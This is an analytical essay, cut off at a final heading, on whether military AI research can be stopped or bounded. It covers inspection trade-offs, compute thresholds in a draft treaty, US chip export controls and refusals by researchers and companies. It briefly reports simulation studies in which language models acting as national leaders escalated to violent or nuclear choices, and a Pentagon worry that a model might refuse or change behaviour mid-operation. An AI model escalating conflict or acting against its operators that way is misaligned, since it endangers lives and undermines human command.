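If satellites and spies alone gave the rival a 10% chance of catching a cheat, cheating would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6. The state would therefore cheat, and the rival, foreseeing this, wouldn't sign. Inspections could raise the chance to 25%, but they would also expose secrets. Suppose the deal is worth 8 to the inspected state before subtracting the harm from that exposure. If the harm is 3, the state still gains 5 and lets the inspectors in. If it is 12, the state would be 4 worse off than with no deal, so it refuses, even if it never meant to cheat. The harm affects whether the state joins but not the 25% threshold, because the state suffers it whether or not it cheats.

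Coe and Vaynman's own model is more elaborate. Slightly simplified in notation, their condition for a deal without inspections is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A secret attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. If it succeeds, the cheating state gets *G* more than it would have after being caught and punished. The left-hand side is the cheating state's expected loss. τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded (in the model, everyone notices once it has), and δ discounts the future. *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding conflict and the costs of arming.

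The penalty was a fixed 30 in the invented example, but in the model the rival can threaten only to end the deal, so the penalty can't be larger than what the deal was saving. If AI takes up about 1% of the US defence budget, limits on it would save the United States little money, so it would lose little money if the deal ended. Avoiding an accidental war could be worth far more, though.

In the model, exposure is dangerous because the inspecting state may use what it learns to attack or to build weapons suited to its rival's weak points. Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspected state is no longer safe. If compliance requires a 25% chance of detection, a deal is possible when the inspected state is safe with inspections that give up to a 40% chance, but not when it is safe only up to 15%.

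Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three historical cases. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. It also planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, so American suspicions had some basis. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections to be sure that Germany remained weaker. The great powers did limit their largest warships, which spies could monitor without inspectors. Most Cold War agreements, including the ABM Treaty, likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

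The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, though the trade-off may not explain all of that arming. Still, the Iraqi case is strong evidence for the central claim, because a government with nothing left to hide refused to be fully open, accepted years of sanctions, and was eventually invaded.

The theory also implies that the size of AI's military advantage would not by itself make states unwilling to give it up. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, rivals could reach a deal however great the temptation to cheat. In the invented example, raising the gain from cheating to 1,000 raises the necessary chance of detection to about 97%. That is demanding, but inspectors who could go anywhere at any time might achieve it. The rival would then learn of any cheating at once and be no worse placed to respond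 than if it had never signed. A large advantage makes a deal difficult because it requires more inspection, which also reveals more of the inspected state's other secrets.

This holds for rivals at peace who both want to avoid the cost of arming. An army already at war, as Ukraine's has been, wants better seekers for next month's fighting, and inspections would not reduce that demand.

### Where software falls

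Nearly all military technology has civilian counterparts, yet states have managed to limit some of it. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two properties to explain why states could limit some technologies but not others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on what the object looks like, whether engineers develop the military version differently, where and how armed forces deploy it, and how fast someone could convert a civilian version. Integration is the range of tasks the technology performs in the armed forces and the civilian economy, not the number of countries that own it. Inspecting a highly integrated technology is risky because inspectors may learn about weaknesses in many other systems that contain it or are near it.

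Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies with which modern states have armed themselves. The results largely fit their expectations:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian versions** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: agreements with several means of checking | Warships and aircraft: some agreements, checked by national intelligence or limited access |
| **Hard to tell from civilian versions** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and later space technology: almost no agreements |

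They call the bottom-right combination the "dead zone", because a state needs close inspection to detect cheating and cannot safely allow it.

AI is not among the 24. The study covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them. It excludes technologies that only support or improve them, such as microprocessors, electricity and communications, and most military AI seems to belong in this excluded group. Vaynman and Volpe say that no international agreement limits the excluded technologies, but they don't count this as evidence for their theory, because states would gain little from restricting these technologies and so have had little reason to try.

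But AI does badly on the two properties. The recognition model in the earlier example has many uses, and an outsider cannot tell the two versions of the seeker apart. An inspector who studied how a seeker recognises tanks might learn how to disguise tanks from it and from every other weapon that used the same model.

AI's many uses may be as much of an obstacle to limiting it as the problem analysts often stress, that inspectors cannot see what software does. Outsiders also have trouble telling a peaceful nuclear programme from a military one, but states accept nuclear inspections because inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about tanks or aircraft. If AI's many uses are such an obstacle, a limit on one kind of weapon, kept by a few units at a few sites, should be easier to negotiate than a limit on military AI in general.

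A technology's place in the table can also change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles but failed to agree, largely because outsiders could not reliably tell military rockets from civilian ones. By the 1970s military missiles stood in underground silos at isolated sites, while civilian rockets stood above ground at launch centres, and the two governments agreed on limits. Satellite photography had also improved, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets themselves had become easier to tell apart. Nothing suggests that military software is becoming easier to tell from civilian software, and armies have strong reasons to reuse civilian code.

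### Can researchers make agreements easier to check?

Scientists could perhaps invent a test to make software distinguishable, even if it is unlikely to become so by itself. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory urge their colleagues to try. They describe a problem under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25, although the two looked identical from outside. Experts built a detector that could distinguish them by the neutrons their warheads gave off, without much disruption to the base.

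The detector illustrates how to ease the trade-off, although Fujimoto and Benz do not present it that way. Inspectors could use it to check the one thing the treaty required them to check, while learning little else. In terms of the invented example, it raised the chance of detection without much increasing the harm from exposure.

Fujimoto and Benz admit that AI has no equivalent. Some researchers study what happens inside trained neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts generally accept. The paper proposes work on tests for dangerous capabilities, on rules about which code, data and logs a state would share, and on monitoring the computing power used for military AI. It also recommends epistemic communities, which are networks of experts with shared knowledge, standards of evidence and aims, modelled on the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists worked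 to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in world politics. Geist had recommended something similar ten years earlier.

Such communities may be able to change how governments see their interests. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had five large language models (the kind of software behind chatbots) play national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. Xu and colleagues reported similar results for 12 newer models in 2025. The models tested are already old, and a simulation with no real consequences is weak evidence about a war. But a general who takes the results seriously has a selfish reason not to let a model make command decisions, and would also want rival generals to keep people in charge. The findings have little bearing on a drone's seeker,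 which doesn't decide whether to escalate a crisis.

Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that their basic premise, that arms control reduces catastrophic risk, may be wrong. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify than biological weapons, because software is intangible and changes quickly. They say that getting every advanced military power to open its AI systems looks, for now, like "an insurmountable hurdle", and point out that New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. They argue that these obstacles make the risks more urgent, and Human Rights Watch responds similarly to doubts about a ban on autonomous weapons.

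Arms control also requires willing states, and neither urgency nor better detectors can make them willing. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be seriously open to an agreement before anyone can work out how to enforce it, and finds that they do not seem to be. The Soviet proposal to ban research on space weapons never got past the question of willingness. But according to New Books Network, Jane Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) shows how domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control between adversaries possible. If she is right, it would be useful to have verification methods ready before such upheaval occurs.

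### Slowing and shaping

The arguments so far support the claim that military AI research cannot be wholly prevented, but not the claim that it cannot be slowed or shaped. Complete prevention is as close to impossible as anything in arms control, because a ban fails if one team in one country carries on in secret and its results matter. Civilian science would keep supplying such a team with methods, and inspectors would probably not find it.

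A partial limit is easier to enforce than a ban. With the invented numbers, a one-in-four chance of being caught was enough to change a state's behaviour. Coe and Vaynman make a related point about nuclear weapons: a state that may keep a hundred needs less monitoring than one that may keep none, because a few hidden warheads matter much less when it already has a hundred. Something similar should apply to AI. An armed force that continues its own research, especially on defences, has less to fear from a rival's secret project than one that has given up all such work. This is a strategic argument for bounding military AI, separate from the technology's benefits. The argument is weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons, because models are easier to copy than warheads.

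Governments can also shape research without a treaty by choosing what to fund, as Congress did with missile-defence tests in the 1980s. A defence ministry could spend more on finding out when seekers fail and less on removing the operator. A ministry acting alone would worry about its rivals, but research on reliability is useful to an army whatever its rivals do.

Slowing the research is harder to assess. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, note that nuclear weapons evolved over decades, whereas AI can change substantially while diplomats are negotiating. A delay of two or three years, if anyone could achieve it, would therefore be worth more than it was with missiles.

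How easily a ban can be checked depends on which step it targets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants. Making the weapon is quick, needs little space, could happen at many military bases, and can pass for testing of ordinary explosives. The ban on production is easier to check even though production comes first, so early stages are not always the hardest to see. Software has no equivalent of an enrichment plant, but training large AI models requires physical chips that inspectors could count.

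## Could research be stopped by controlling chips and computing power?

Controls on computing power could stop some military AI research, chiefly the training of very large general-purpose models, but would barely affect the software that lets a small drone choose its own target. Computing power still attracts most of the attention because chips are physical objects that outsiders can count, while anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset.

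### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in one data centre. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can therefore detect and measure this work, and exclude people from it by denying them chips. A few firms dominate the supply chain. When the paper appeared, the Taiwanese company TSMC produced the large majority of the most advanced chips, only the Dutch company ASML built the lithography machines that TSMC needed, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre processors.

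Large data centres also need a lot of electricity. One Nvidia H100, the chip that researchers often use as a unit of measurement, draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that the transmission lines for such a site are visible even in public satellite images. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would also be visible by satellite.

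Sastry and colleagues compare chips to uranium, because inspectors track nuclear programmes largely by accounting for material and watching enrichment plants. They admit the comparison is loose. Chips aren't radioactive, so radiation sensors at borders can't detect them. A more serious difference is that anyone who downloads a trained model can skip most of the computing that went into it, whereas learning how a bomb works doesn't remove the need for uranium. Sastry and colleagues say at the outset that "specialized AI applied to military use" probably needs other kinds of control, because it may take very little compute.

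### A draft treaty that would forbid research

The report by Scher and colleagues contains the most detailed proposal to ban a class of AI research. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task) as a threat to human survival. Their draft treaty would bind governments, including their armed forces, although it is not about weapons. It would restrict research, which the missile-defence and laser agreements did not. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and either could veto decisions made under it.

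Article IV limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. For a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to hand over its code, give supervised access to its data, and then get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of models that existed before the treaty would have a lower ceiling of 10²³. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they say nobody can confidently predict that before training it.

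States would have 120 days to put every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. Inspectors there could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also slow the connections between chips, which would hamper training but still allow people to run existing models. Other inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

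The size of a cluster determines both how quickly it could break the limits and how easily others could find it:

| Cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Difficulty of finding it, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
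| 100 | 1.2 days | 4 months | Hard below this size |
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | Challenging |
| 1 | 4 months | 32 years | The draft does not try |

Limits on chips would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could train it in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, equalled about two years of ordinary improvement.

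Article VIII therefore restricts research itself. It covers better methods of training general-purpose AI, methods of spreading training across many small sites, and improvements to AI chips and their manufacture. An international technical body would classify each topic as controlled or prohibited. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and make it available for review. They could not conduct prohibited research or allow anyone else to do so, and funding, teaching or publishing it would also break the treaty. Research on specific applications would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general cognitive abilities. The draft's examples include medical diagnosis, industrial automation and "robotics for specific tasks".

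The draft's restrictions on research have some precedents within countries, though not between rivals. A 1946 American law made information about building atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. Scher and colleagues still call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and defend theirs only because they think the alternative could be human extinction.

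It would be hard to check that scientists were obeying. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, few enough to monitor. But millions of people know the basics, and Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers trying a new approach on ordinary computers might escape notice. Inspectors could also visit a suspicious site, but only if every member of the treaty's executive council agreed. At first its only members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection on its own territory, and would have good reason to if it were running a secret programme.

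The treaty's penalties begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a forbidden project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its hardware, even in a country that had never signed. A country leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters, whereas the ABM Treaty did not require a departing country to give anything up. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for such an agreement.

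### Sabotage without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. The idea borrows from nuclear deterrence, but the threat is to data centres instead of cities.

Big data centres are good targets because they are fragile and hard to hide. As rough precedents, Scher and colleagues mention Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly made by the United States and Israel that wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

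But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, so a government might doubt that its rival would carry out the threat. Deterrence also requires both sides to know what would provoke an attack. If nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it, a rival might strike a harmless project or let a dangerous one pass. Even a successful attack may only delay the research, because the owner can buy new chips and may have kept copies of the model elsewhere. Fear of attack would also encourage governments to spread their chips over smaller, better protected sites, which would make the research harder to detect.

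The threat is even weaker as a way of preventing military AI research in general. No government is likely to risk a major war over a slightly better drone, and the lab training its software might be an ordinary office.

### What the limits would mean for a drone

The seeker in the earlier example shows how little compute some military research needs. Suppose its recognition model takes 30 billion operations to process one image and three times as many to learn from it. If engineers show the model 100,000 images 300 times each, training takes

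(3 × 10¹⁰) × 3 × 10⁵ × 300 = 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations.

That is less than a three-thousandth of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 10²². At the speeds in the table, a single H100 would finish in under an hour. The figures are invented, but even if the true number were a thousand times higher, the engineers would not need to tell anyone.

Some AI already in military use needs little computing power. Gupta and Reddie (2026) report in *The LLM Mirage* that Ukraine's armed forces use models with millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. The models run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer roughly 14 times less powerful than one of the company's H200 data-centre chips. *Zhousidun*, a dataset of Chinese origin, is used to train software that finds the radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Such software depends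 much more on good pictures of the right ships than on a data centre.

The draft treaty's legal terms would also allow the seeker, because target recognition is a specific application and the draft restricts research only if it makes AI more generally capable. The treaty would apparently permit most work on drone navigation, military logistics and software that proposes targets. Armed forces could also keep using existing general-purpose models on monitored chips. An arms controller worried about autonomous weapons would find this boundary strange, because it would stop a company from training a better chatbot but let it build a seeker that targets people.

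The draft would forbid some military projects. An army could not train a powerful new general-purpose model to plan campaigns or find weaknesses in enemy networks, nor could it study how to train one across scattered bases. The draft predicts that armed forces and intelligence agencies will resist monitoring, so it would allow foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive data centres, which are also where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden military project.

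### Export controls as practised

The United States already restricts chip sales to hold back China's military research. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes the purpose as keeping China from acquiring technology that could help modernise its military. A year later the department extended the rules to less capable chips and more countries, partly because traders had been getting around them.

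Since then American policy has changed direction several times. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers, capped many countries' imports of computing power and, for the first time, controlled the export of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models. Officials said the rule would keep the technology away from adversaries. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, replied that the rule would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

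That December the administration went further and allowed approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, with the government taking a 25% charge. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that the newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits and that officials hoped limited H200 sales would slow China's efforts to make its own chips. Gupta and Reddie blame such reversals on the government's failure to specify what "weaponization" it wanted to prevent. Without that definition, nobody had to show that selling the chips was safe, and the argument turned to trade.

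On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the new rule, in force since 19 November, formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and dropped its control on model weights. The government still has the legal power to control models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a letter that required a licence before anyone could transfer Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person.

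The November rule is mainly aimed at Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that the seller knows will provide "significant volumes" of compute to companies based in China and certain other countries. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. That equals about 758 H100s, at 15,824 units each. A Chinese customer could still complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days at a data centre just below the threshold. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with some exceptions, because officials think traders there may pass them on to China.

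### Did the controls slow China?

American export controls probably slowed China's AI work to some extent, but nobody has shown by how much. Chinese companies have gone to great trouble to get American chips, which suggests that they felt the shortage. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that chips rented abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Huawei's processors have improved but still trail Nvidia's.

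But Tencent and DeepSeek trained some of the best models of their time on chips that the rules allowed, according to Gupta and Reddie. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if American companies stopped work, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That is a small lead after three years of controls, though it might have been smaller without them.

Weak enforcement accounts for some of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls assume governments can check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when traders divert it and stop people from renting it remotely, but the controls provide no way to do any of this. Engineers have proposed chips with built-in locks or usage records, but *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that enforcement proposals are still mostly policy ideas, not designs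 anyone could build. It can also become unclear where a chip has gone. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, diverted Nvidia chips to China.

All of this evidence concerns commercial models, so it reveals little about China's military research, which was the stated reason for the controls. A chip shortage may slow an army that wants its own large language model, but building a better seeker takes only the sort of hardware found in hobby robots. Even perfect export controls would not restrict American military research, so they are a way for the United States to stay ahead in military AI rather than a way to prevent it.

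### ChatBIT and models that anyone can download

An army can also avoid the cost of training a large model by using one that somebody else has trained. The American company Meta published the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, under a licence that forbade military use. Researchers linked to China's army nevertheless used Llama to build ChatBIT, a model for military purposes.

They did not need Meta's data centres to do it. Once developers have the weights, they can fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on examples from their own field. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). Fine-tuning a model of 13 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of military text would take about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or a couple of hours on one H100 at the speeds in the table. The draft treaty would not require anyone to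 report this fine-tuning.

A licence is a weak barrier in such a case. Meta can refuse to deal with a customer who breaks its terms, but a foreign army that has already downloaded the weights needs nothing more from Meta, which has little hope of making it delete them. Export controls on chips don't help either, because Meta did the expensive computing before the army was involved. Sastry and colleagues consider published weights a significant threat to any system of compute-based control, because a person with moderate skill can bypass the cost of training.

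ChatBIT is a chatbot that answers questions about military matters, not a weapon, and it does not prove that open models give armies a decisive advantage. But the same method would work with a more capable model, and a government can't recall an open model after its release.

### Which research compute controls could reach

Even for large models, the controls may weaken with time. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which each increase in scale brings a smaller improvement, so cheap AI models gradually catch up with expensive ones. If so, it concludes, restricting total compute may not keep advanced AI from spreading everywhere. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues instead that more efficient methods also help the developers with the most chips, who should therefore keep their lead.

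Each argument fits a different kind of military research. In cyber operations, where one side's software competes directly with the other's, a lead matters even if both sides improve, and control over chips could preserve that lead. A weapon's seeker, however, only has to recognise a tank reliably enough to hit it. Once a small model can do that, it matters little that a rival has a much larger one.

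Compute controls could restrict an army's attempts to train its own large general-purpose models, as long as the army depends on foreign chips or has accepted inspectors. They could also delay such work in a country that has to smuggle, rent or build its hardware. Sastry and colleagues suggest that the controls may determine when and to whom a capability spreads, more than whether it spreads, and that others should use the delay to prepare defences.

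Controls on chips and computing power could not stop research on target recognition for drones, the fine-tuning of published models, or most work on better algorithms, which are the kinds of research most likely to produce an autonomous weapon soon. Gupta and Reddie would judge AI by intent and by what it can do in tests, rather than by the computing power behind it. That standard could cover a weapon's seeker, but applying it to a foreign army would require obtaining the seeker or persuading the army to submit it for testing.

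## Can scientists and companies stop it by withholding their work?

Scientists and companies have often refused military work, but none of the best-known refusals stopped a field of research. Usually others took over the work, or the people who refused settled for promises about its use. Unlike treaties and chip controls, refusal needs no agreement between rival states. It also withholds the skill of the people who build the software, which an army can't download.

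Refusal might matter more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz point out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons. But armed forces that want the most capable general-purpose AI models have to buy them from companies, which can attach conditions or decline to sell.

### American physicists and missile defence

In 1985 physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois started a pledge not to seek or accept money from SDI, President Reagan's missile-defence programme. They argued that no system could reliably protect the American population from a Soviet attack, and that a partial defence would speed up the arms race. They also feared that if famous universities took part, the programme would look respectable to Congress. By mid-1986 about 6,500 professors, researchers and graduate students had signed, including more than half the professors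 in the country's 20 leading physics departments.

The pledge covered only SDI, so its signatories could still take other military money. SDI could manage without them, since most of its budget went to defence contractors and government weapons laboratories. Its science office also received more proposals from universities than it could fund. Congress gave SDI less than Reagan asked for, and the physicists' doubts may have contributed to that, but members also worried about the cost and the ABM Treaty.

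David Parnas, a computer scientist who had consulted for the US Navy and had no objection to military work as such, resigned from an SDI advisory panel in 1985 for a different reason. He argued that nobody could trust the software that would run the missile defence, because engineers could never test it under realistic conditions before a war. Research on the software continued without him. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gave a similar reason when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in autonomous weapons.

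### Japan's universities

The Science Council of Japan, which officially represents the country's scientists, declared in 1950 that it would never take part in research for war. It renewed the declaration in 1967, after news that the US Army had helped pay for a physics conference in Japan. These declarations covered research itself, on any military subject, so they went further than the treaties on biological weapons, missile defence and lasers. The council could not enforce them, but many universities followed them.

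In 2015 Japan's defence ministry began offering grants for basic research that might have military uses. The council responded in 2017 with a statement that upheld the earlier two, criticised the government's influence over the funded projects, and asked universities to review such applications on technical and ethical grounds. Universities submitted 58 applications in the first year of the grants, but only about ten a year by the end of the decade.

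Of all these refusals, Japan's has the clearest evidence of having reduced research, though only at universities. The ministry could still fund companies and public institutes, and it had its own laboratories. The refusal also weakened over time. In 2022 the council's president wrote to the government that it was no longer possible to sort research simply by whether it might have military uses, and university applications have since risen again.

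### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018 the South Korean university KAIST opened a centre for defence AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia who had helped organise the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons, arranged a boycott. In April more than 50 researchers from about 30 countries announced they would not work with KAIST until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The president did so within days, and the researchers called off the boycott.

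The researchers got what they asked for, which did not include closing KAIST's centre. The centre continued its work, and its announced projects included decision support for commanders, navigation for large unmanned submarines, and software that recognises and tracks objects. An arms company could later build that kind of tracking research into a seeker that selects its own targets, even though the university had kept its promise. The boycott also relied on the fact that KAIST, as a university, needed foreign colleagues for joint papers, visits and reputation. A government laboratory working in secret needs them much less.

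### Google and OpenAI

Under a contract for Project Maven, Google helped the Pentagon identify objects in drone video. After the press reported this in March 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June the company said it would let the contract lapse the following year. It also published principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

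Maven continued without Google. The American data company Palantir and other contractors did the work, and Maven grew into one of the Pentagon's main AI systems. Google removed its pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Two executives wrote at the time that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on technology that supports national security.

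OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when it quietly deleted that phrase from its usage rules. It kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons or harm people, and said that some national security work fitted its mission. By the end of the year it was working with Anduril, an American arms company, on defences against drones.

Both companies changed their minds without any government forcing them to. Each had made its promise independently and could withdraw it without anyone else's agreement, while rivals were selling to the same customer.

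### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic was already a military supplier when its dispute with the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) began. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military customers allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

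In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for each restriction. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A promise to obey the law would therefore not be enough to prevent them. Nor would it be enough to prevent the use of autonomous weapons, because no American statute bans them and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on autonomy in weapons.

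The reliability argument supports bounding military AI research rather than preventing it, because it does not object to autonomous weapons in principle. In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei said that Anthropic had offered to do research with the department to make such weapons more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

The department objected to a supplier setting such limits at all. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the department held that it, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools. When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the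 under secretary who led the negotiations, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions.

If Michael's account is right, it is the department's best argument. An officer who has to call a supplier during an attack has lost some control over it. The department could avoid this by using another product for such missions, but it would need to have one ready.

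### What the government did

At the February meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry towards national defence, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential.

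Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could deal commercially with Anthropic, even on civilian work. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* notes that, as of September, no other American company had ever received the designation.

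Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that the company had become hostile in the press, had sought a role in approving operations, and had questioned the use of its technology in one of them.

The evidence for sabotage was weak. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down Claude once the department had installed it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Two days after writing the memo, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, saying "we are very close here". Officials later discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for cyber defence.

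Anthropic's refusal did not remove Claude from the war. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a March Washington Post report that the Pentagon was still using the model to support its bombing campaign in Iran. Anthropic's two restrictions did not cover that campaign as a whole.

### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's order. Under the terms it published, the department could use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also said it would keep its technical safeguards on the models. In a memo to staff that the press obtained, Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater". Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly agreed to the "all lawful" standard a few days earlier.

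OpenAI's clause covers the same subject as Anthropic's, but the Pentagon controls where OpenAI's limit lies. If the department decided that a drone no longer needed human control, and no law or regulation required such control, the clause would no longer apply to that drone. Anthropic's restriction would have stayed in place until the two sides renegotiated it. OpenAI's technical safeguards could matter more than its contract, since a model's refusal does not depend on the customer's good faith. But the Pentagon's stated fear about Anthropic was that a model might refuse requests in the middle of an operation.

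### Two courts and two laws

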